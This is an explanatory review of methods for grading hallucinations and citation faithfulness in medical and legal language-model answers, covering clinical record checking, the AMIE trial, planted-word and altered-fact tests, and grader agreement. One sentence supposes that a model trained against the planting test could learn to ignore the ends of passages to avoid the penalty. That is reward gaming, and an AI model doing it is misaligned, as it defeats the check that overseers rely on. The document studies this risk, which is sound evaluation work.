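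The study covers one small model and one area of law, and it notes that real tenants' accounts are messier than benchmark questions. Referring people elsewhere is also harder than recognizing that they need help. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes a test of 23 AI models on civil legal problems, in which the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services.

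## Scoring clinical answers against the patient's record and medical sources

A clinical answer depends on both the patient's record and general medical knowledge, and it can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, the 74-year-old woman's scan showed an ejection fraction of 60%. If a model says that her ejection fraction is 30% and that she therefore has heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, it has misread her record but reasoned correctly from the wrong figure. If it reports the 60% correctly but concludes from it that she has the reduced type, it has made a medical error.

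Researchers use "hallucination" for two kinds of failure. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) applies the word to incorrect statements that contradict established knowledge. The evaluators in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* (2026) looked instead for claims that the patient's notes did not document.

### Checking text against the record

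A hospital record can run to hundreds of notes, so a doctor may have to search for a long time to verify one sentence. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a system that does the searching and checking. They tested it on the part of a discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. For each of 100 intensive care patients, they used a doctor's account and a second one that Llama 3.1 70B wrote from the patient's notes.

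The system splits the account into claims and the notes in the patient's record into short statements. For each claim, it gives an LLM judge the most relevant statements in chronological order, along with the type of note each came from. The judge labels the claim supported, not supported or not addressed.

One of Llama's accounts concerned a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. The judge labelled 27 of its 30 claims as supported. It labelled the claim that he had been vomiting as not addressed, because the retrieved notes did not mention vomiting. It rejected the claim that doctors had put in a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse. Doctors had put in a tube, but according to the nurses' notes, they did so for a planned procedure and removed it soon afterwards.

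The judge also labelled a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, as "not supported", explaining that the notes described extensive heart problems but did not mention cardiomyopathy. That reason fits the label "not addressed" better.

Clinicians found these labels difficult too. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each of 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours in total, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. They agreed on 88.5% of the claims from Llama's accounts, but on only 34.0% of those that at least one of them had labelled "not supported", which is about the figure that three clinicians would produce if they always split two to one. Some of this drop occurs because the subset excludes claims that all three considered supported, but agreement would have stayed high if the clinicians had reliably recognized the same claims as unsupported. Chung and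 colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote and adjudication, and their system matched the resulting labels on up to 92.7% of statements.

Agreement was lower for the accounts doctors wrote, at 73.3% of claims. Those doctors had spoken to patients and colleagues and had read notes from other wards and clinics. The dataset contains only intensive care notes and some test reports, so a doctor could write something true that no available note supports. Comparing the doctors with Llama by support rate would therefore be unfair, because Llama had only the notes in the dataset.

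In the doctors' accounts, 19.8% of sentences could not be labeled because they were not complete statements of fact. Many were fragments, and others were instructions or questions. When a language model rewrote the accounts as claims, that share fell to 0.4%, though rewriting can remove a doctor's hedges.

### Sound inferences and invented findings

Diagnosis requires going beyond the record. A doctor who reads about crushing chest pain infers a heart problem that the patient never mentioned. Graders therefore have to allow some inferences while rejecting invented findings, and the two are hard to distinguish.

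*MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train medical models to reason from evidence, scores an argument from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria: logic, medical accuracy, faithfulness to the case, clarity, and use of all the relevant findings. It illustrates the scoring with examples. The standard case is a 55-year-old smoker with high blood pressure who is sweating and has had crushing chest pain for two hours, spreading to his left arm. His ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows the pattern of a heart attack in the front wall of the heart. The case gives no blood test results and does not mention breathlessness.

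| Faithfulness score | Example |
|---|---|
| 2 | The argument cites the crushing pain, its spread to the left arm and the sweating |
| 1 | The argument adds that the pain probably came with shortness of breath |
| 0 | The argument reports a troponin level of 15 ng/mL as proof that heart muscle has died |

The breathlessness and the troponin level are both plausible, but neither is in the case. Raised troponin is, if anything, the better guess, because nearly every patient with this kind of heart attack has it within hours, while many are never short of breath. So the scores cannot depend on how likely the added detail is to be true.

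The two examples differ in other ways. The troponin level is a precise laboratory result, so a reader would assume the blood test had been done and might not order it. It is also the main support for the conclusion. The breathlessness is hedged, and the conclusion does not depend on it.

Those differences do not always occur together. A model might write that the troponin is "probably raised", which is hedged and almost certainly true. It might also state without hedging that a patient is short of breath, which is a common symptom but could decide whether a doctor suspects heart failure. Mu and colleagues allow minor, reasonable assumptions and forbid invented key information, but a grader still has to decide which details are key, which depends on the question.

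Some graders are stricter about inference. The evaluators in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* checked explanations of why a patient might return to the emergency department. If an explanation mentioned that the patient was homeless, they looked for homelessness in the notes and did not accept an inference from demographic data alone. This is sensible even if such inferences are often right, because a colleague reading the explanation would assume the patient had reported being homeless. For measurements such as heart rate, the evaluators accepted a close approximation.

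Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by planting something false in the question. Any substantive detail a model gives about a non-existent treatment, for example, is unsupported, so graders do not have to decide whether it was a fair inference. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, and 45 of the questions named something that does not exist. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (2026), a review of 11 studies, cites evidence that models gave detailed responses to invented clinical details in up to 82% of cases. Such tests measure how readily models accept a false detail, but not how often they invent details when the record is accurate.

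### Medical accuracy and cited sources

An argument can include every finding correctly and still be medically wrong, so Mu and colleagues score medical accuracy separately. In the chest pain case, placing the heart attack in the lower wall of the heart instead of the front wall loses one point, because the main diagnosis stays the same. Calling the ECG pattern harmless loses both points.

Another case concerned a man in his twenties whose hands swelled and wrinkled after contact with water. AlphaMed-8B, a small medical model, chose the right diagnosis from four options. A human expert gave its argument 2 for faithfulness because it described the history and the biopsy accurately, but 0 for medical accuracy because it treated the diagnosis and one of the other options as separate diseases, although the first is a variant of the second. The argument also scored 0 for logic because the model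 announced the diagnosis before comparing the options. Checking only the final answer and the patient's details would have missed both problems.

To see whether this was common, Mu and colleagues sampled 2,000 correct answers from each of several models and had three LLM judges score the arguments. Their own model, also called MedCEG, averaged 8.64 out of 10, and the next best averaged 7.89. AlphaMed-8B matched MedCEG's 75.41% accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but scored as low as 0.98 out of 2 for logic. Its developers rewarded it only for correct answers, while MedCEG's training also rewarded arguments that covered the important findings and connected them to the diagnosis.

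The judges may have favoured MedCEG, because the third judge may have been Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the arguments from which Mu and colleagues built MedCEG's training data. The paper names the third judge as GPT-5 in one place and Gemini 2.5 Pro in another. Such a bias would not explain why AlphaMed-8B's arguments scored so much worse than those of other models that were no more accurate.

A reader can check a medical answer against the sources it cites. Fan and colleagues asked whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article about health misinformation, adds a third question: whether the source is adequate for the reader's situation. Adequacy depends on the study's design and date, the people it covered and the authority behind it. In the heart failure case, a model might recommend a drug and cite a real trial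 in which it reduced deaths. If every patient in the trial had a reduced ejection fraction, the source exists and supports the claim about the drug, but it is a poor basis for treating a woman whose ejection fraction is 60%. A legal answer has a similar problem when it cites a real authority from the wrong state.

In *Prompt matters* (2024), a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers checked whether every cited source existed and contained the information attributed to it. They found invented sources, real sources that lacked the information, and links that led to a different source from the one named but one that did contain the information. SourceCheckup, a later test, measured whether cited sources supported the individual medical statements in models' answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that SourceCheckup found working links did not guarantee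 full support, even for models that search for sources before answering.

A citation to the patient's record can be easier to check than one to a medical article. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2026), models had to answer patients' questions about their hospital stay in at most 75 words and cite particular sentences of the clinical note. A reader can then check each short answer against a few sentences. But the note can confirm only what happened to the patient, not whether the answer's medical explanation is right.

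### Severity and omissions

A hallucination rate counts every unsupported claim equally. Allaf and Ozcan point out that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would have very different effects on a clinician who acted on them. They sort errors into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers to test whether the models that hallucinate most are also the most dangerous. Researchers rarely study this kind of risk. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risk to patients. The checklist also reports that published hallucination rates for such summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

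One way to include severity is to give dangerous answers a label of their own. Khatibi, Wang and Rahmani (2026), in *MedAstra*, a system for answering spoken medical questions, propose a set of four labels for an LLM judge. The judge tries them in a fixed order and stops at the first that applies:

1. **Unsafe:** the answer adds a personal diagnosis, a judgement of urgency or treatment advice that goes beyond the question and the evidence.
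2. **Unsupported:** the evidence does not support the main claim, or contradicts it.
3. **Partial:** the evidence supports the main claim but not some important detail.
4. **Supported:** the evidence supports every important claim.

The judge does not see the right answer and may not use outside knowledge, so a correct answer can be labelled unsupported. The judge must also see exactly the text that the model saw. MedAstra's software searches whole passages but shows the model at most the first 200 characters of each, so a judge with the full passage could find support that the model never had.

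When an answer has more than one problem, the order in which the judge considers the labels determines which one the answer gets. Suppose a doctor asks only which type of heart failure the woman has. A model correctly answers "preserved", cites her scan, and adds that she should stop taking her diuretic. The main claim is supported, but the added advice makes the answer unsafe. If the judge checked for support first, it might label the answer "partial", the same label it gives to answers that get a minor detail wrong.

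A single label also loses information, because "unsafe" doesn't show whether the answer's main claim had support. The "unsafe" label is for answers that go beyond the question, which are not always the most harmful ones. If a doctor asks for a dose and the model invents one, a judge might label the answer only "unsupported" because it doesn't go beyond the question. Khatibi and colleagues say that "unsafe" is not a validated measure of harm. They have not yet published any results with these labels, and they withdrew earlier faithfulness percentages because they had no record of how those had been judged.

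None of the four labels covers omissions. An answer that recommends a drug without mentioning the patient's allergy to it could be labeled supported, because every claim it makes might be in the evidence. To find an omission, a grader needs to know what the answer should have contained. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2026), clinicians list the key facts for each hospital stay, and several language models vote on whether a summary includes each one. Mu and colleagues' criterion for the use of findings similarly checks diagnostic arguments for omissions. In the chest pain case, an argument earns full marks only if it also mentions findings that count against other diagnoses, such as the absence of leg swelling, which makes a blood clot in the lungs less likely. An argument that diagnosed a heart attack from the pain and ignored a normal ECG would score 0.

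Omissions had a higher rate than hallucinations in two studies that counted them separately. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from experiments in which models wrote clinical notes. Across 18 combinations of models, prompts and workflows, the hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. If hallucinations occurred independently at that rate, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

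The other study, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), tested treatment recommendations for stroke. It compared models working alone with a system that divides the work among several agents, and rated safety separately.

| Measure | Model alone | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (%) | 33.6 | 20.6 |
| Omission rate (%) | 38.5 | 24.5 |
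| Mean clinical safety score | 3.70 | 4.01 |

The hallucination rate fell by well over a third, but the safety score rose by only about 8%. The scales are too different for an exact comparison, though the results show why both measures are useful. In one published case, the model identified the relevant details of the patient's condition, but an invented detail then led it to the wrong treatment.

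### The AMIE trial

These studies grade what models write, but in practice a doctor usually reads the model's answer before anyone acts on it, and may correct its mistakes or be misled by them. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that graded doctors' final assessments. The doctors used AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google that could search the web and criticize its own drafts. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now several generations old.

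The trial used the files of 107 consecutive patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a group of nine assessed each patient, and one of the two, chosen at random, had AMIE's help. That cardiologist could read AMIE's assessment and ask it questions in a chat window. AMIE had only the written reports of each patient's tests, while both cardiologists could also look at the scans and recordings. The files did not include the patient's history or a physical examination, and the researchers withheld the genetic results.

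Both cardiologists used the same form to record the most likely diagnosis, any further tests, a treatment plan, and whether the patient needed a specialist centre. One of three subspecialists then compared the two forms and graded each, without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE. The figures in the table are percentages of the 107 patients.

| Subspecialists' judgement | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
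|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant error | 13.1 | 24.3 |
| Missing content | 17.8 | 37.4 |
| Better assessment overall | 46.7 | 32.7 |
| Better treatment plan | 45.8 | 29.9 |
| Better choice of further tests | 43.9 | 30.8 |

With AMIE's help, cardiologists made significant errors for 14 patients instead of 26, and left something out for 19 instead of 40. All the differences in the table are statistically significant. The subspecialists did not clearly prefer either group's diagnoses, so AMIE helped mainly with planning tests and treatment.

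The subspecialists also recorded whether each assessment contained content that did not belong, which was the blinded grading's closest measure of unsupported claims. They found no significant difference between assessments made with and without assistance, but O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that assistance lowered the rate of erroneous extra content.

After each case in the trial, the cardiologists who used AMIE answered a question about whether it had hallucinated. They reported no hallucination for 98 patients (91.6%) and a probably clinically significant one for seven (6.5%). For example, AMIE assumed a patient's sex when the reports did not state it, and confused measurements of the aorta during exercise with measurements at rest.

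In one case, AMIE stated that an MRI scan showed left ventricular hypertrabeculation, an excess of muscular ridges inside the heart's main pumping chamber, but the scan report described no such ridges. The error was serious in that clinic because hypertrabeculation is the defining sign of noncompaction, a condition that 21 of the 107 patients had. When the cardiologist questioned the finding, AMIE acknowledged that it was not in the report.

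AMIE often corrected itself when challenged, which O'Sullivan and colleagues find reassuring. But the cardiologist had to suspect the error first. A model that withdrew every statement a doctor questioned, whether true or false, would also have passed this test.

Because users reported the hallucinations, the 6.5% leaves out any they failed to notice. O'Sullivan and colleagues say that cardiologists identify most hallucinations, but the trial cannot show this without an independent comparison of AMIE's assessments with the test reports. The lower error rate is indirect evidence that few unnoticed hallucinations did serious damage. But it is a net figure, so AMIE may have introduced some errors while preventing more.

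The users' reports about omissions are open to similar doubt. In 93.5% of cases, users reported that AMIE had missed nothing, yet the subspecialists found missing content in 17.8% of the assessments written with its help. These figures describe different documents, and a cardiologist could have left out something that AMIE had mentioned. But some of the difference may come from things that neither AMIE nor its user noticed.

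AMIE made one of its mistakes because it did not have the dates of a patient's tests. An MRI scan and an ultrasound scan gave different ejection fractions, and AMIE concluded that one of them must be wrong. A cardiologist found in the patient's chart that the patient had received treatment between the two scans, so both results were right.

The trial has other limits. All the patients came from one clinic and had already had many of the tests a general cardiologist would need to order. The subspecialists worked at the institution where the researchers had developed AMIE's prompts. Because the cardiologists assessed files, the results cannot show whether patients would have done better.

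### Tests that score only the answer

Many medical studies still measure only whether the final answer is right. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* (2026) argues that doctors judging advice also consider whether the reasoning accounts for the relevant details, since the duration of a symptom or a second illness can change the diagnosis.

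Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, gave 14 models 449 multiple-choice questions from a course that prepares cardiologists for their board exam. Each model answered with and without passages from 123 guidelines, consensus documents and textbooks. All 14 scored higher with the passages. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising 32.6 points to 57.5%, and DeepSeek R1 the least, rising 1.2 points to 88.1%. People who take the course average about 78%.

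Tarabanis and colleagues prompted the models to choose a letter and then explain the choice, but scored only the letter. The results therefore do not show how many of the right answers came with a sound explanation, or how many the retrieved passages supported. This matters most for DeepSeek R1, the strongest model. It answered most questions correctly without retrieval, so retrieval could hardly raise its accuracy. Retrieval might still have greatly increased the number of answers that a doctor could trace to a guideline, or it might not have, and the accuracy figures would be the same in either case.

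Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that *Cardiology-Chat*, another retrieval system, had an accuracy of 79.6% on 182 exam questions and an F1 score of 80.7 on lists of diagnoses for 49 real patients. They also report a "Support@5" of 84.0%, which rates the passages that the search returned, not the answers.

Yang and colleagues did check reasoning when they prepared the system's training data. They had one model write arguments for about 9,200 questions with known answers and a second model compare each argument with medical guidelines. They rejected arguments that failed this check, even those that reached the right answer. After repeated attempts at repair, they kept about 7,000. They did not report running the same check on the answers the finished system gave in its tests.

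## Testing whether a model used the source it cites

A model that learned the deposit rule in training can answer "30 days" from memory and then cite the current statute, which supports the answer. Comparing the two can't show whether the model used the statute, so researchers change the model's input and ask the question again.

### Memory against context

When a passage conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model's answer shows which of the two it relied on, and this varies by task. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote lecture, conflicts often lead models to rely on the passage when they verify claims. When they answer common-sense questions, where conflicts are rarer, models more often rely on what they learned in training.

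In medicine, models can follow the passages they are given too readily. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions that compare treatments, along with the clinical trial reports needed to answer them. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, another medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the altered trials. One model set out to compare the "ladder" arm of a trial with the standard arm. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, altering the trials raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

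These models had not learned a result for a trial of ladders in training, only the general fact that ladders are not medicine. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a model has learned a specific answer and the passage gives a different one.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a few stray words could attract a citation. If a citation reflects what the model relied on, adding irrelevant text to another document should not affect it, provided the answer stays the same. Their test has four steps:

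1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the copied statement.

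The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, using a version compressed enough to fit on one processor. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. When the researchers planted the words in a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 55% for passages it had already cited for something else, and 57% for passages it had judged relevant but not cited.

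The study's headline figure, that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, comes from the last of these conditions. It measures how often planting words in a passage leads the model to cite it, which may be very different from how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. The second answer repeated the original statement in only 63% to 70% of cases, and the rates appear to cover only those cases. Command R+ can cite several passages for one statement, so it may sometimes have added the altered passage while still citing the real source.

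### Adding a control

A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control for this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could change a citation but not add more. A program copied the four consecutive words with the most characters from each cited sentence.

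In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in its prompt.

For the control, the model answers from the same passages without the planted words. Subtracting the control rate leaves the effect of the planting:

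- Attributable rate = P(cite given planted) − P(cite given control)

The table gives the results for Natural Questions. "Cited" refers to the altered passage.

| Where the words went | What counted | Cited with planted words | Cited in control | Attributable rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passage, not cited before | Citation for the same claim | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| Passage from another question | Citation for the same claim | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
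| Passage cited for another sentence | Citation anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |
| Passage cited for another sentence | Citation for the same claim | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 | +13.0 |

The control rate in the first row is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks its most likely next token, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage for the claim. The control in the second row required new runs because an unrelated passage might attract citations on its own. Across four models and four sets of questions, models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 control cases.

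The 84% raw rate in the third row (79% to 90% across the four sets of questions) is meaningless because of how Khan and Bhuyan selected the passages. They chose passages that the first answer already cited for another sentence. The model cites all of them again even without planted words, so the control rate is 100% and planting can only lower it. When only citations for the planted claim count, as in the last row, the same passages show an effect of about the usual size. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations in this stricter way, so the selection problem does not necessarily explain their 55%.

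For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, all of which draw on Wikipedia. On RAGTruth, which uses other web text, it was 2.9% (25 of 864). Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but the combined rate is 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. Answers on RAGTruth are also longer, and the study can't show whether length or the type of text explains the difference. Rates for hospital notes or statutes could also differ.

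### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Their training used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards a final answer that matches a reference answer. R-Search's training also rewards steps in its search. None of the rewards depends on which passage the agent cites. The table gives attributable rates, in per cent, for retrieved passages that the first answer did not cite.

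| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any of the four sets of questions. R-Search had a higher rate than the base model on all four, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

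The agents' developers had trained them to search in several rounds, but Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages and asked for a single answer. The agents might cite differently when they do their own searching. Search-R1 also replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the rates for different models do not cover the same questions.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. EvidenceRL's grounding reward would not replace this penalty, because it rewards an answer that the record supports whether or not the model used the record. A model might avoid the penalty by learning to ignore the ends of passages, where the planted words always appear.

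### What a moved citation shows

A moved citation does not prove that the model answered from memory. If someone adds "return deposit within 30 days" to a passage about the maximum deposit, the passage now roughly states the rule, and a model told to answer from its passages has some reason to cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this explanation but have not checked by hand how often it applies. It is less convincing when the planted words are only a fragment, as in the Batman case, where they end before naming Ledger's role.

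Post-rationalization means answering from memory and then attaching a document that seems to match. The planting test provides evidence only for the second step. The Qwen model could have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and then chosen its citation by looking for similar words. In that case the answer came from a source, and only the method of citing was poor.

Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citation relies on shallow matching between question and document. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts affected its tendency to start a citation. That tendency depended a lot on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document,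 such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The internal state at the answer itself was not among the most influential parts.

When van Dort and Heuss amplified the parts of a model that made citing more likely by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had left out, and its answers hardly changed. They conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering. They studied one small model, mainly on short questions about single facts, so longer answers may work differently.

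Shallow matching could still cause serious errors in law. The current and repealed deposit statutes probably share nearly all their wording, so a model that cites by matching words could take "30 days" from the current statute and cite the repealed one.

### Altering the fact

A more direct test for reliance on memory is to change the fact. In the heart failure case, a researcher could change the woman's ejection fraction from 60% to 30% throughout her record and ask again. If the model still answers "preserved", its answer is not based on the scan.

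Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with dates and other numbers in general-knowledge questions. They took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

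The test covered five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, the smallest, to 15.7% for Llama. Among the Qwen models, the share generally rose with size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. The four largest models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages. The citations for claims from memory pointed to passages that no longer contained the number in the answer.

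The rate also depended on how far the researchers moved a date. The figures are the percentages of claims from memory.

| Change in the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

A model is right to reject an altered source that dates the first iPhone to 1967, so a high rate of rejection is not always bad. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and that small, plausible changes come closest to measuring where an answer came from. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the altered figure along with the original one and a warning that the source might be wrong.

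The changes also have to be complete. At first the researchers altered the text of passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the date as 2029. A model that read the true year in the title could then be wrongly counted as answering from memory. Correcting this cut the measured rate of answering from memory for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. A hospital record would be harder to alter completely, because the same ejection fraction may appear in a scan report, several progress notes and a discharge letter.

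Even when a model's answer changes to match an altered passage, its original answer may not have come from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, and for 191 of those it followed the altered passage over its memory. But before the change, memory and passage agreed, so either could have produced the original answer.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument for ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the altered passages contradicted the answers from memory. A reliable entailment model should have detected the contradictions, so the result suggests that these classifiers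 often miss a changed number.

### Removing the passage

Researchers can also remove a cited passage and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model needed that passage to give that answer. Otherwise, the model may have used its memory, or another passage may contain the same fact. Abbas and colleagues scored how well removal shows whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model.

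Removing retrieved passages can reveal influences that the citations leave out. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that removes each of ten retrieved passages in turn and measures how much the answer's wording and citations change. In the paper's worked example, one cited passage had only a weak influence, while seven uncited passages changed the output. But the system sets its threshold for influence at or near the median for each question, so about half the passages will normally count as influential. The test requires about eleven runs per question, so Faizan and Alharthi switched it off for their full run of 7,405 questions and have no overall rate.

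When an agent searches step by step, a source it doesn't cite can also affect what it looks at next. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) studies agents that explore a network of linked facts. Removing the cited items substantially changed the answers and made them less accurate, but items the agents visited and didn't cite also affected the results.

### Legal and clinical material

No one appears to have published results of the planting test on medical or legal text. The closest legal experiment, *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026), tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It kept the facts of a case the same, changed the legal authority, and checked whether the model's verdict changed.

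In one task, models read an excerpt from an American court decision and chose which of five statements of law belonged in it. When the researchers replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their choice in at most 21.7% of cases. The rest of the excerpt was unchanged and may well have been enough for a lawyer to make the same choice both times, so this result doesn't show that the models ignored the precedent.

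In another task, models judged whether the facts of a case violated the right to private life, and then whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. The verdict changed in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the question changed it in only 13.8% to 23.3%, so the models did respond to the legal authority to some extent. But changing the authority also changes the question, and "no violation" may be the right answer to both questions.

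Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which the two right answers differed. In twelve such cases about confidentiality agreements, the models changed their verdict 50.0% to 66.7% of the time. The researchers interpret this as weak dependence on the authority, but ordinary mistakes could produce the same figures. The models' accuracy on the main set of these contract questions was between 57.7% and 76.7%. If a model answers each of two yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, independently, its answers will differ in 58% of such cases (49% with both right and 9% with both wrong).

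Other evidence suggests that legal citations can contribute little to a model's answers. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, gave four models multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar exam without any documents. The prompt asked for reasoning but not citations, yet the models cited statutes. Liao then added a sentence allowing them to leave out an article number if they were unsure of it. On civil law questions, the share of answers that cited articles fell from between 71% and 90% to about 5% for three of the models, while their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. These models evidently did not need to write down an article number to choose an answer, but they may still have used what they remembered of the law. Liao draws no conclusions about their internal reasoning.

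In medicine, the nearest tests examine a model's stated reasoning. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tests closed models on 100 medical exam questions by removing one step of a model's explanation at a time and checking whether its answer changes. A review, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), calls the faithfulness of reasoning the clearest gap in clinical evaluation and a study of this design the closest attempt to fill it. A model could pass such a test and still cite the wrong part of a patient's record.

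Tests of newer general models have measured whether they cite the right lines, which is different from whether they used them. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid two relevant lines in long texts and asked models to answer a question and cite both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first line 64.6% of the time and the second only 21.4%. The second line agreed with general knowledge, so a model may have relied on its memory for that fact and faithfully left the line uncited. When the second line instead contradicted general knowledge, models' scores for giving the right answer and citing the right lines generally fell more than their scores for the right answer alone.

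The planting and altering tests need only a model's written answers, so outsiders could run them on closed models too. It is unclear whether anyone has done so with the strongest models of late 2026.

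## How far the graders themselves can be trusted

Nearly every hallucination rate given so far depends on a grader that can be wrong. Human experts, entailment models and LLM judges make different mistakes, and researchers usually estimate these mistakes by checking how well one grader agrees with another. Agreement scores are easy to misread because they depend on the mix of answers being graded as well as on the graders.

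### Measuring agreement

Suppose two graders check the same 100 claims.

| | B: supported | B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **A: supported** | 90 | 4 |
| **A: unsupported** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 claims. But each of them marks 94% of claims as supported, so they would agree on about 89% (94% × 94% + 6% × 6%) even if they handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

- κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

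Here kappa is (0.920 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. This low value points to a real problem, because the graders agreed on only two of the ten claims that at least one of them called unsupported.

One test can have a much higher kappa than another despite lower raw agreement. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which used questions about statutes, an LLM judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. Wrong answers were common in that test, so chance agreement was only 55% and kappa works out at about 0.74. Kappa does not show whether the judge was stricter or more lenient than the humans. Of all answers, the judge rejected 10.8% that the humans accepted and accepted only 0.9% that the humans rejected. It therefore marked 62.1% of answers correct, compared with the humans' 72.0%.

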